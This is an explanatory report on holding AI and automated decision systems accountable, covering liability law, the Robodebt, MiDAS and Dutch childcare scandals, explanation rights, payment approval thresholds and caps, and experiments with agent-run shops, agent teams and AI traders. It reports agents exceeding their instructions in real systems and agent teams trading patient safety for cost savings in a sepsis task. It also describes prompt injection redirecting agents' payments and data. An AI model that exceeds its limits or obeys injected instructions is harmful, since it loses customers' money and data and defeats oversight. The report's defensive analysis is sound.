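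The driver had been looking away from the road, so she bore some of the blame. A loan officer who must confirm two hundred refusals a day has a better excuse. In the grants case, the letters gave McDonald's email address for urgent questions, so an angry grantee would have written to the one official who had tried to spare some of the projects. Before blaming whoever signed, an investigator should find out whether that person had the time, information and authority to prevent the error. If not, the investigator should look at who set the workload.

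### Who pays under current law

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that this covers the whole supply chain. A bank cannot use the argument even if it cannot see how its supplier's model works, so it has to negotiate a contract under which the supplier shares the cost.

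The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives no example of a defendant winning with this defence. Air Canada tried a similar one after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay him C$812.

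Business groups objected that the bill might keep out all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A bank can still argue that it tested its agent thoroughly and that no reasonable firm would have expected the error. The law probably changes little for someone with a strong case, but they no longer have to argue about whether software can be to blame. In autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators went much further, calling for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

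Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that "product" now includes software and AI, and that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is plausible. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but by June only about a third had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

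The legal blog Inside Privacy expects more claims, partly because the directive covers psychological harm and small amounts of property damage. It does not cover purely financial loss. A patient injured by a medical system's faulty dose can claim under the directive, but a family whose benefits an AI system wrongly stops usually cannot. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made other legal claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

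UK financial firms must decide in advance which manager is responsible for what. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas he or she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine the manager, but it must show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready.

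A bank that relies on an AI supplier's assurances could put one of its managers in much the same position. The regime is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the person held responsible has the power to delay a launch or hire more reviewers. But the regime doesn't require any senior manager to be specifically responsible for AI, and nobody knows exactly which steps count as reasonable. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance on this by the end of the year.

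All these rules work only if the injured person can find a defendant. That may be hard if the bakery's supplier was an AI agent that took a deposit by email and disappeared. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of registering agents, as companies register before they do business, so that others can trace an agent's actions to a person or firm. They also discuss legal personhood, which would let a court hold an agent itself liable if it had assets to pay for the damage.

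Registration seems safer than making agents legal persons. If an agent were a legal person with €10,000 in its account, it could do €1 million of damage and the firm behind it would lose only the €10,000. Companies already use subsidiaries in this way, and lawmakers would need to require minimum assets or insurance to limit it. Fraudsters will not register their agents, so registration would help mainly if banks and marketplaces refused to deal with agents that had no registered owner.

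### Three benefit scandals

Liability law helps people who can afford to sue and know that someone has wronged them. Many people who depend on benefits lack both the money and the knowledge. In three well-known cases, governments used automated systems to pursue claimants for money, and it took the people affected years to get the practice stopped.

| | MiDAS, Michigan | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
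|---|---|---|---|
| People wrongly pursued | About 40,000 | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents |
| Start | October 2013 | July 2016 | Mid-2000s, with a risk model from 2013 |
| Clear outside warning | April 2015, a federal lawsuit | March 2017, a tribunal ruling | August 2017, an ombudsman's report |
| End of the practice | August 2015 | November 2019 | October 2019 |

Michigan's MiDAS system looked for unemployment insurance fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers' reports. It sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have had a job in March. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, it could record fraud and demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount. The state later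 reviewed 40,195 findings that the system had made alone and found 85% of them wrong. Of another 22,589 findings in which staff had some involvement, 44% were wrong. Staff involvement was associated with a much lower error rate, but 44% is still unacceptable for accusations of fraud.

Robodebt made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals, so the program divided each total by 26. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The program would treat her annual income of A$26,000 as A$1,000 in every fortnight. It would wrongly count her as having hidden earnings while on benefits, and she would be asked to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from six years earlier.

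The government's lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted the result for the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. Rulings at that level were not public, and by not appealing, the department avoided a higher ruling that would have been published. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case. It has since repaid about A$750 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

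The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims officials should examine. One of its inputs was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. Officials did not learn why the model had picked a family. The model did not order anyone to repay, but the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost parents the whole year's benefit. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents appealed and lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

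None of these systems was an LLM, and Robodebt's central step was a division that anyone could check. Better technology might have avoided the averaging, but it would not have helped the Dutch parents, because the officials and judges were applying a harsh rule as they understood it. The Australian tribunal found the fault within eight months, but nobody was obliged to look for it in other cases. An overseer who sees a successful appeal should ask the agency to search for every decision made the same way and to pause debt collection until it has done so.

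### The right to an explanation

People can contest a decision much more easily if they know the reasons for it. The GDPR entitles people subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this means in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information firm, rated her a poor risk.

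The Court decided that the firm has to explain how it actually used her data to reach the result, in terms that she can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough. The firm might satisfy the rule by telling her how different data would have changed the outcome. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs her interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy. The ruling goes further than the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which established when a score counts as a decision but not how much a credit bureau has to explain.

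Suppose the baker applied for her loan in her own name, and the model put her chance of default at 14%, above the bank's limit of 12.5%. A useful explanation would be that without the two missed payments on her record, the figure would have been 11% and the bank would have lent. If she never missed those payments, she now knows what to dispute. But the bank could have cited a different change that would also have led to approval, such as three more years in business. It might prefer that one if it knew its data on missed payments were unreliable. A regulator should therefore ask the bank to list several such changes.

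This is harder if an LLM wrote the refusal. If asked for its reasons, the LLM will write a plausible account that may not match what produced the result. The bank can get better evidence by changing one fact in the file and running both versions through the system. It should run each version perhaps twenty times, because the answer may vary even when the file stays the same.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will let people seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer what role a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right is broader than the GDPR rule, which covers only decisions that are essentially automated. Article 86 also applies when an official decides on the basis of the AI's output, so it would cover many refusals that an officer signs. But it depends on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, so people probably cannot rely on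 it before December 2027.

### Options that disappear from the screen

An explanation covers only the reasons that someone recorded. Software can prevent an official from considering a reason, and then neither the claimant nor a court will see that anything is missing. Eli Talbert's *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) describes this problem in eCAT, the program that US disability examiners must use for first decisions on claims. eCAT takes examiners through a five-step legal test on a series of screens and then produces the official explanation, which judges later read.

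The Social Security Administration once updated eCAT so that examiners could no longer use a certain medical-vocational rule to settle a case, although the regulation had not changed. Someone reading the file later would assume the examiner had not thought the rule relevant. Talbert argues that such a change can amount to a new rule, which in US law usually requires public notice and a chance to comment.

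The example is fairly weak evidence of harm. The agency wrote that it wanted to stop examiners from using the rule "inadvertently", which sounds like it was correcting a mistake. The rule concerns people who can still do heavy work and generally counts against them, so the change may have helped some claimants. Talbert's stronger example is a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to recommend whether to detain people. That agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

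He would not require a public process for every software update. His test covers systems that officials must use in decisions about legally protected interests, that limit which lawful reasoning officials can use, and that shape the record a court will see. To look for such limits, an overseer can list every outcome and argument the law allows and try to enter each one in the software. She should repeat this after each update. If an LLM drafts decisions, she can give it files in which an unusual exception clearly applies and count how often its drafts mention the exception.

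### What appeals reveal about the error rate

Appeal results alone can't show how many of an AI system's decisions are wrong, though agencies and companies often treat them as a measure of quality. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 80 win. Nobody has reviewed the other 900 refusals, so a critic can't conclude from these figures that 80% of all refusals were wrong, and the agency can't conclude that only 8% were.

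Between 80 and 980 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, or 8% to 98%, depending on how many of the 900 that were not appealed were wrong. This range remains even if every appeal was decided correctly. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, which suggests that the overall rate is well below the 80% found among appeals. But people who were ill, did not speak the language well or never opened the letter may have had equally good cases.

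These numbers are close to those for private Medicare plans. KFF, a US health research organisation, found that in 2023 patients in these plans appealed about 12% of refusals of treatment that needed advance approval, and won about 82% of those appeals at least in part. An insurer that pays only when someone appeals can profit from wrongful refusals, much as the WISeR contractors can.

A random audit can estimate how many refusals were wrong but never appealed. The overseer picks 100 of the 900 refusals at random and has qualified people decide them again from the full file, without seeing the original result. If they find 10 wrong, that suggests about 90 wrong refusals among the 900. Adding the 80 from the appeals gives 170, or 17% of all refusals. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate is probably between 13% and 24%. If the auditors had found no errors, it would probably be below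 11%. At an hour per file, the audit takes 100 hours, which is little for an agency that makes thousands of decisions. People the audit finds were wrongly refused should get their benefits without having to appeal.

State officials have long reviewed a random sample of cases each month in SNAP, the US food-stamp programme, and federal staff check some of their reviews. Under a 2025 law, states whose reviews show a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits from October 2027. The federal government had always paid that cost in full. A state that distributes $2 billion a year would owe $300 million if its error rate were 10.5%, and nothing if it were 5.9%. The national rate was 10.9% in the 2024 fiscal year, so states have good reason to try AI that looks for mistakes before they pay benefits.

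The payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households that receive food stamps (SNAP), but not families whom the state wrongly refused. If an AI check flags an application as doubtful, a caseworker can therefore protect the state's error rate by rejecting it, even if the family was entitled to help. SNAP has a separate audit of refusals and terminations, but a state does not have to pay a share of benefits for doing badly on it. A legislator who wanted AI checks to reduce both kinds of error would have to tie money to the results of that audit too.

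## Limiting what an AI agent may do without approval

Audits and appeals correct decisions that have already taken effect. That may be too late when an AI agent has sent a payment or agreed to a contract, so a firm has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without approval. This depends mostly on how much a mistake could cost, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely a reviewer is to notice it.

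In the bakery example, the bank can set a different limit for each of the lending agent's steps:

| Step | The agent may do alone | A person must approve | The software blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing page of the lease | Write to the bakery | Write to the landlord | Sending the bakery's file outside the bank |
| Check the records | Read the bakery's file | Request a file on a linked company | Reading other customers' files |
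| Approve the loan | Up to €20,000 | Larger loans | Changing the €20,000 limit |
| Pay out | To the account in the contract | To a different account | Paying without a signed contract |

The bank should build these limits into the software that executes the agent's steps, because telling the LLM about them is not enough. In 2026, agents from several developers exceeded their instructions in real systems. If the LLM writes out a payment that breaks a limit, the payment software can refuse it.

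An agent's access to data should also be limited. Suppose the agent reads emails from applicants and can open the whole customer database. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an email (prompt injection) and get the agent to send him other people's records. He would get much less if the agent could open only one file at a time. Each agent should also have its own login, so that the bank can see which agent did what and withdraw its access without locking out the staff.

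The log should record what the software executed as well as the reasons the agent gave. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance on such controls in June 2026. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets out 12 non-binding practices for firms to choose from. Most concern AI in general and cover topics such as the board's role, data quality and suppliers. The advice on agents is mainly in the practices on human oversight and cyber security.

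The draft suggests giving agents and their sub-agents the minimum access they need, listing prohibited actions, and restricting contact with outside systems until the firm is confident the agent can handle it safely. For payments, especially with customers' money, it suggests requiring one or two people to approve amounts above a certain value, and having a person execute the payment instead of giving the agent direct access. Firms should log each agent's transactions and watch for agents that open more records than their task requires. They should also investigate reviewers who approve everything.

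One suggestion in the draft that attracted particular attention was that firms could adapt their personnel controls as they use more agents, and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". This is partly sensible, because an agent, like an employee, needs an identity, a manager, and access rights that end when the job does. But a clerk who has handled £5,000 invoices well for a year will probably be sensible about a £50,000 one, and she knows without being told not to pay the same invoice repeatedly. An agent's good record is weaker evidence of how it will handle new situations, partly because the supplier may replace the underlying model overnight.

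In its July reply to the consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, broadly agreed with the FSB about the benefits and risks of AI but asked it not to turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). The final version, published on 15 October, strengthened the advice on agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

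The FSB also dropped the "synthetic employees" idea. It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A firm should therefore review an agent's permissions once a year and after every such change.

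### Where to set the approval threshold

The draft mentions approval "above a certain value" without naming one, so each firm has to work out its own. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing a payment, *p* the probability that the payment is wrong, *d* the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches, and *L* the loss if a wrong payment goes through. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*. It pays for itself if this is more than *c*, which means if

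*L* > *c* / (*p* × *d*).

Suppose a British wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A review takes a clerk ten minutes and costs £4, one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the clerk catches half of the wrong ones. The threshold is 4/(0.001 × 0.5), or £8,000. It moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Situation | *p* | *d* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier | 0.1% | 50% | £8,000 |
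| New supplier | 1% | 50% | £800 |
| Regular supplier, better agent | 0.01% | 50% | £80,000 |
| Regular supplier, rushed clerk | 0.1% | 10% | £40,000 |

The wholesaler should therefore set a lower threshold for new suppliers than for regular ones. In the last row, the rushed clerk catches so few errors that her reviews are worth the money only for very large payments. Her poor checking doesn't make a £30,000 payment any safer, so the wholesaler should give her more time or find another check, such as software that compares each invoice with the order.

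*L* is the possible loss, which can differ greatly from the size of the payment. If the wholesaler usually recovers three quarters of any money it sends to a regular supplier by mistake, a £32,000 payment puts only £8,000 at risk. An email containing the customer list costs nothing to send, but the loss could be far above the threshold.

The formula also leaves out correct payments that the clerk wrongly stops. If she stops 1% of them and each delay costs £50, that adds about 50p to the cost of a review and raises the threshold to about £9,000. The formula works with averages, so it suits a firm that can absorb an occasional large loss. With the better agent, a payment of £79,000 would go through unreviewed, and a small wholesaler might not survive losing that much once.

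The hardest number to estimate is *p*. As with the claims in a report, it takes about 3,000 checks without an error to show that *p* is probably below 0.1%. Until then, the wholesaler should assume *p* is higher and review more.

### Why small payments need a cap as well

Suppose the agent makes 40 payments a day, of £500 each. That is 10,000 payments in a year of 250 working days, and about ten of them will be wrong, at a cost of £5,000. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost £40,000 and save £2,500. So the wholesaler is right not to review them, but it has to budget for the losses.

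This calculation assumes that errors occur independently. But a software fault could make the agent repeat one £500 payment every minute, sending £720,000 in 24 hours without any single payment coming near £8,000. The wholesaler can limit the loss with a daily cap on total payments. If the agent normally spends £20,000 a day and the payment software holds everything beyond £30,000 until a person reviews it, the fault can cost at most £30,000 that day. If the fault begins on a Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday, the agent can also use up the caps for Saturday and Sunday, so the wholesaler needs a weekly cap too.

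A monthly cap on the total paid to each supplier would also catch split payments. A fraudster who knows the approval threshold can send three invoices for £6,700 instead of one for £20,100. The cap has to cover all the firm's agents together, because ten agents with separate £30,000 caps could pay the same fraudster £300,000.

### When an agent buys for a customer

A shopper who uses an agent also sets limits on it, but a merchant and a bank that have never dealt with the agent must be able to trust those limits. ChatGPT and Gemini have steadily added shopping features since the start of 2025 (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one attempt to record the shopper's consent. According to *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study of trading agents (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Google developed AP2 with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard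 and PayPal, and the protocol relies on cryptographically signed "mandates". Each signature is made with a secret key, which might be stored on the shopper's phone. Others can check that the key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since.

Suppose a woman in Leeds wants a child's bicycle for up to £200. In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, the purchase goes like this if she is there to approve it:

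1. Her agent finds a bicycle and asks the merchant for an offer.
2. The merchant signs a cart that fixes the item, the price and the delivery terms.
3. Her phone shows her the cart. She approves it, and the phone signs it. This is the cart mandate.
4. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and her bank that an agent took part and whether she was present.
5. The bank approves or declines the payment, and the merchant sends the bicycle.

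A shopper who wants the agent to buy while she is asleep signs an intent mandate beforehand. The mandate describes what she wants and sets conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe designed a different protocol, in which the agent gives the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The token enforces a spending cap, while a mandate is mainly evidence of what the shopper agreed to.

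That evidence matters when the purchase is wrong. If the merchant described an adult's bicycle as a child's, the merchant has to put it right. If the description was accurate and the agent bought the wrong size for £180, the woman probably bears the cost, because the payment was within the limits she signed. British consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days, so she may lose only the postage. If the agent paid £240, she can argue that she never consented to the payment, and British banks normally have to refund payments the customer did not authorise. The bank or merchant might try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, depending on their contracts and on liability law.

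An American using a debit card could be worse off, because under US rules a customer who gives someone else her card is generally liable for what that person spends, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop it. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person. Payment and consumer law still apply, and most US states have long recognised contracts made between two programs, so Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) goes a little too far in stating that the legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet. But legislators wrote those laws before software could choose what to buy.

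### Agents that ran shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, a Claude-based agent, began running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. With newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks became rare.

Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. But it could still lose money through discounts, refunds and gifts, so Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It was a poor reviewer because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Both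 agents were also ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them worked better. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic.

In April 2026 Anthropic's partner in the project, Andon Labs, opened a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card to run the shop with two human employees. People kept control of the largest commitment, a three-year lease that comes to $270,000 at $7,500 a month, far more than Luna's budget. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders helped with the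 lease signing and permits. Andon Labs also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

Luna, an AI store manager, forgot to schedule anyone for the store's opening day. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The dismissal may well have been fair, but a firm cannot rely on an agent to enforce a rule it may forget, so the software or a person has to enforce the rule.

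Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was still losing money in September. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a much better first two weeks at a Stockholm café where another agent had full operational authority. There was no similar human-managed business to compare either one with, and novelty probably brings in customers.

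### Agents that traded with one another

In Project Deal, 69 Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend and did not need approval for any deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. A $4 review of an average deal would be worthwhile only if it had at least an 18% chance of preventing a worthless purchase. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, a mistake he would have noticed at a glance.

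Asking users to approve each purchase may not protect them from a weak AI agent, because they may not notice a bad price. Anthropic ran versions of a market in which some participants' agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and others used the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet participants rated the deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made. The participants were volunteers from one company, but the result suggests that someone would also have to compare what different agents pay for the same goods.

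In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulation, up to 100 customers' agents buy restaurant meals or building work from up to 300 businesses' agents. When Bansal and colleagues gave the customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

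The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. Some models were also easy to manipulate. Prompt injection often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely.

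The models date from 2025 and the customers were invented, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's agents. But a spending cap would not have prevented any agent from accepting a poor first offer within its budget. A required procedure might have, such as blocking payment until the agent had collected three offers.

### Teams of agents

Firms increasingly divide work among several agents, which makes it easier to limit each one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing work this way can have a drawback. The study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

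In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

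The teams chose savings more often than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with two other models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points with the others. So a firm cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

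Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none looks after the whole. They had an LLM read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. This association is statistical, and it was much weaker for the recommender, where it held consistently for only one of the five models.

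| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, or separate reviewers do | Unreliable, even when told to look for safety problems |
| Every agent is responsible for safety, or refers concerns to the manager | Did not close the sepsis gap |
| Group chat | Some improvement on sepsis with two models |
| The manager writes a safety specification | Modest and inconsistent |
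| One agent is the safety lead and may change any part | Often closed the sepsis gap, but not with every model |
| Safety lead and specification together | Most reliable on both tasks |

With Opus 4.6, even the combination only partly closed the recommender gap. The combination also did best when teams using Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. In those teams, the lead was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over everyone. The study covers only Claude models, so a firm that uses another developer's agents would have to repeat the tests.

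The remedy conflicts with the advice to give each agent as little access as possible, because the safety lead in the programming tasks could change any file. A bank could compromise by letting the lead read every agent's work and hold payments, but not make or redirect them. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with these limits, but the bank could test one by planting an error that appears only when the agents' work is combined, such as a loan that one agent approves in euros and another pays out in pounds.

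## Monitoring many AI systems acting in one market

A firm can test how its own agents work together, but it cannot test them alongside every other firm's agents. Suppose ten funds each use an AI agent to trade on company announcements, and each agent misreads one announcement in 100, which each fund may find acceptable. If the agents' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten misread the same announcement is 0.01^10, or practically zero. If all ten use the same model and the same news feed, the chance could be close to 1%, and all ten funds would then make the same bad trade at once. Testing any one agent would show the same 1% error rate in both cases.

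Agents can also harm a market without making mistakes. Pricing systems at rival shops may learn that a price cut brings retaliation and stop cutting prices. Each owner then earns more, so only the customers have reason to complain. A supervisor therefore has to watch the market as a whole for systems that make the same errors and for systems that have stopped competing.

### How many independent traders are there?

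Combining many opinions usually reduces error, because some people guess too high and others too low. Correlated errors, the mistakes that different systems tend to make on the same cases or at the same moment, do not cancel out in this way. Let ρ be the average correlation between two systems' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each of *N* systems has an error with variance σ², the variance of their average error is

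σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*.

With independent errors it would be σ²/*N*. The *N* systems are therefore worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Average correlation ρ | Ten systems are worth | A thousand systems are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The result never exceeds 1/ρ, however many systems there are. At a correlation of 0.68, adding the other 990 systems to the first ten barely increases it.

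The last two rows use correlations between LLMs measured by Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. The correlation was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. In their main experiment, copies of a small open model bet on the answers to quiz questions, and the market price served as the group's forecast. Ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone at 70.2%. Forty copies did no better either.

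Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the kind of answer that raters prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 before this step to 0.80 after it in one model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making the group less accurate. However, the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, and models that learned from the same web pages may share those errors more than most other errors.

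Larger models from different companies may be no more independent than smaller ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this probably exaggerates the gap because the human range comes from earlier research. Surprising results also raise the correlation, because they make almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, whether or not they think alike.

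The formula describes a simple average, but traders with more money have more weight in a market. If one fund places half of all orders, its errors matter more than they would in a simple average of all the funds. The formula also leaves out how traders react to one another, which researchers have to study by letting them trade.

### A fund that investors can empty

In three recent experiments, AI traders caused runs on a fund, followed the crowd less than human professionals did, and acted more alike as they became more capable. The findings seem to conflict, so the details of each experiment's design matter.

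The first experiment comes from Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper of the European Central Bank (ECB). Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem it now or stay. An investor who redeems receives 1. An investor who stays receives

2 × θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments and *W* is the number of others who redeem. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling in a hurry: to pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the remaining investors bear the loss. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do.

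Whatever the others do, each investor does best to redeem when θ is below 0.5 and to stay when it is above 0.77. Between those values, each should stay if enough others will stay and redeem otherwise, as in a bank run.

Anand and colleagues gave these decisions to two kinds of AI, Q-learning and an LLM. Q-learning is a simple trial-and-error method. Each learner keeps an estimate of what redeeming and staying pay at each level of θ, usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and then moves that estimate 10% of the way towards the result. It sometimes tries an action at random, but less often as the 500,000 rounds go on. The LLM was DeepSeek's R1. The researchers sent it the rules in 30 separate requests, one for each investor, and it made one decision in each.

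Both the Q-learners and the LLM investors redeemed from weak funds and stayed in strong ones. In the middle range, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56. The LLM investors split, although they had received the same text and the researchers had set the randomness of their answers to the minimum. According to their written reasoning, some stayed because they expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they were preparing for the worst case or assumed that each of the others was equally likely to stay or redeem.

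The researchers then added the risk of default. An investor who stayed received the return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff was the same as before. This made almost no difference to the LLM investors, which calculated the average, but the Q-learners began to run from sound funds.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. A learner with an estimate of 1.6 lowers it by a tenth after each default, so five defaults in a row bring it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is 1 in 3,125, but it will happen given enough rounds. The learner then redeems and rarely tries staying again, so it seldom gets the good results that would correct its estimate. Each learner that leaves also lowers the payoff for those that stay. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove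 effect, after the cat that sat on a hot stove and never sat on a cold one again. Slower learning delayed the runs, and smaller losses in a default made them less common.

In another version, nobody knew θ exactly, and each investor received a slightly different private estimate of it. The LLM investors behaved much as economic theory predicts, redeeming when their estimate was below a threshold. The private estimates gave them a common way to reason about what the others would do. The Q-learners again redeemed too often when the estimates were imprecise.

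### Do LLMs follow the crowd?

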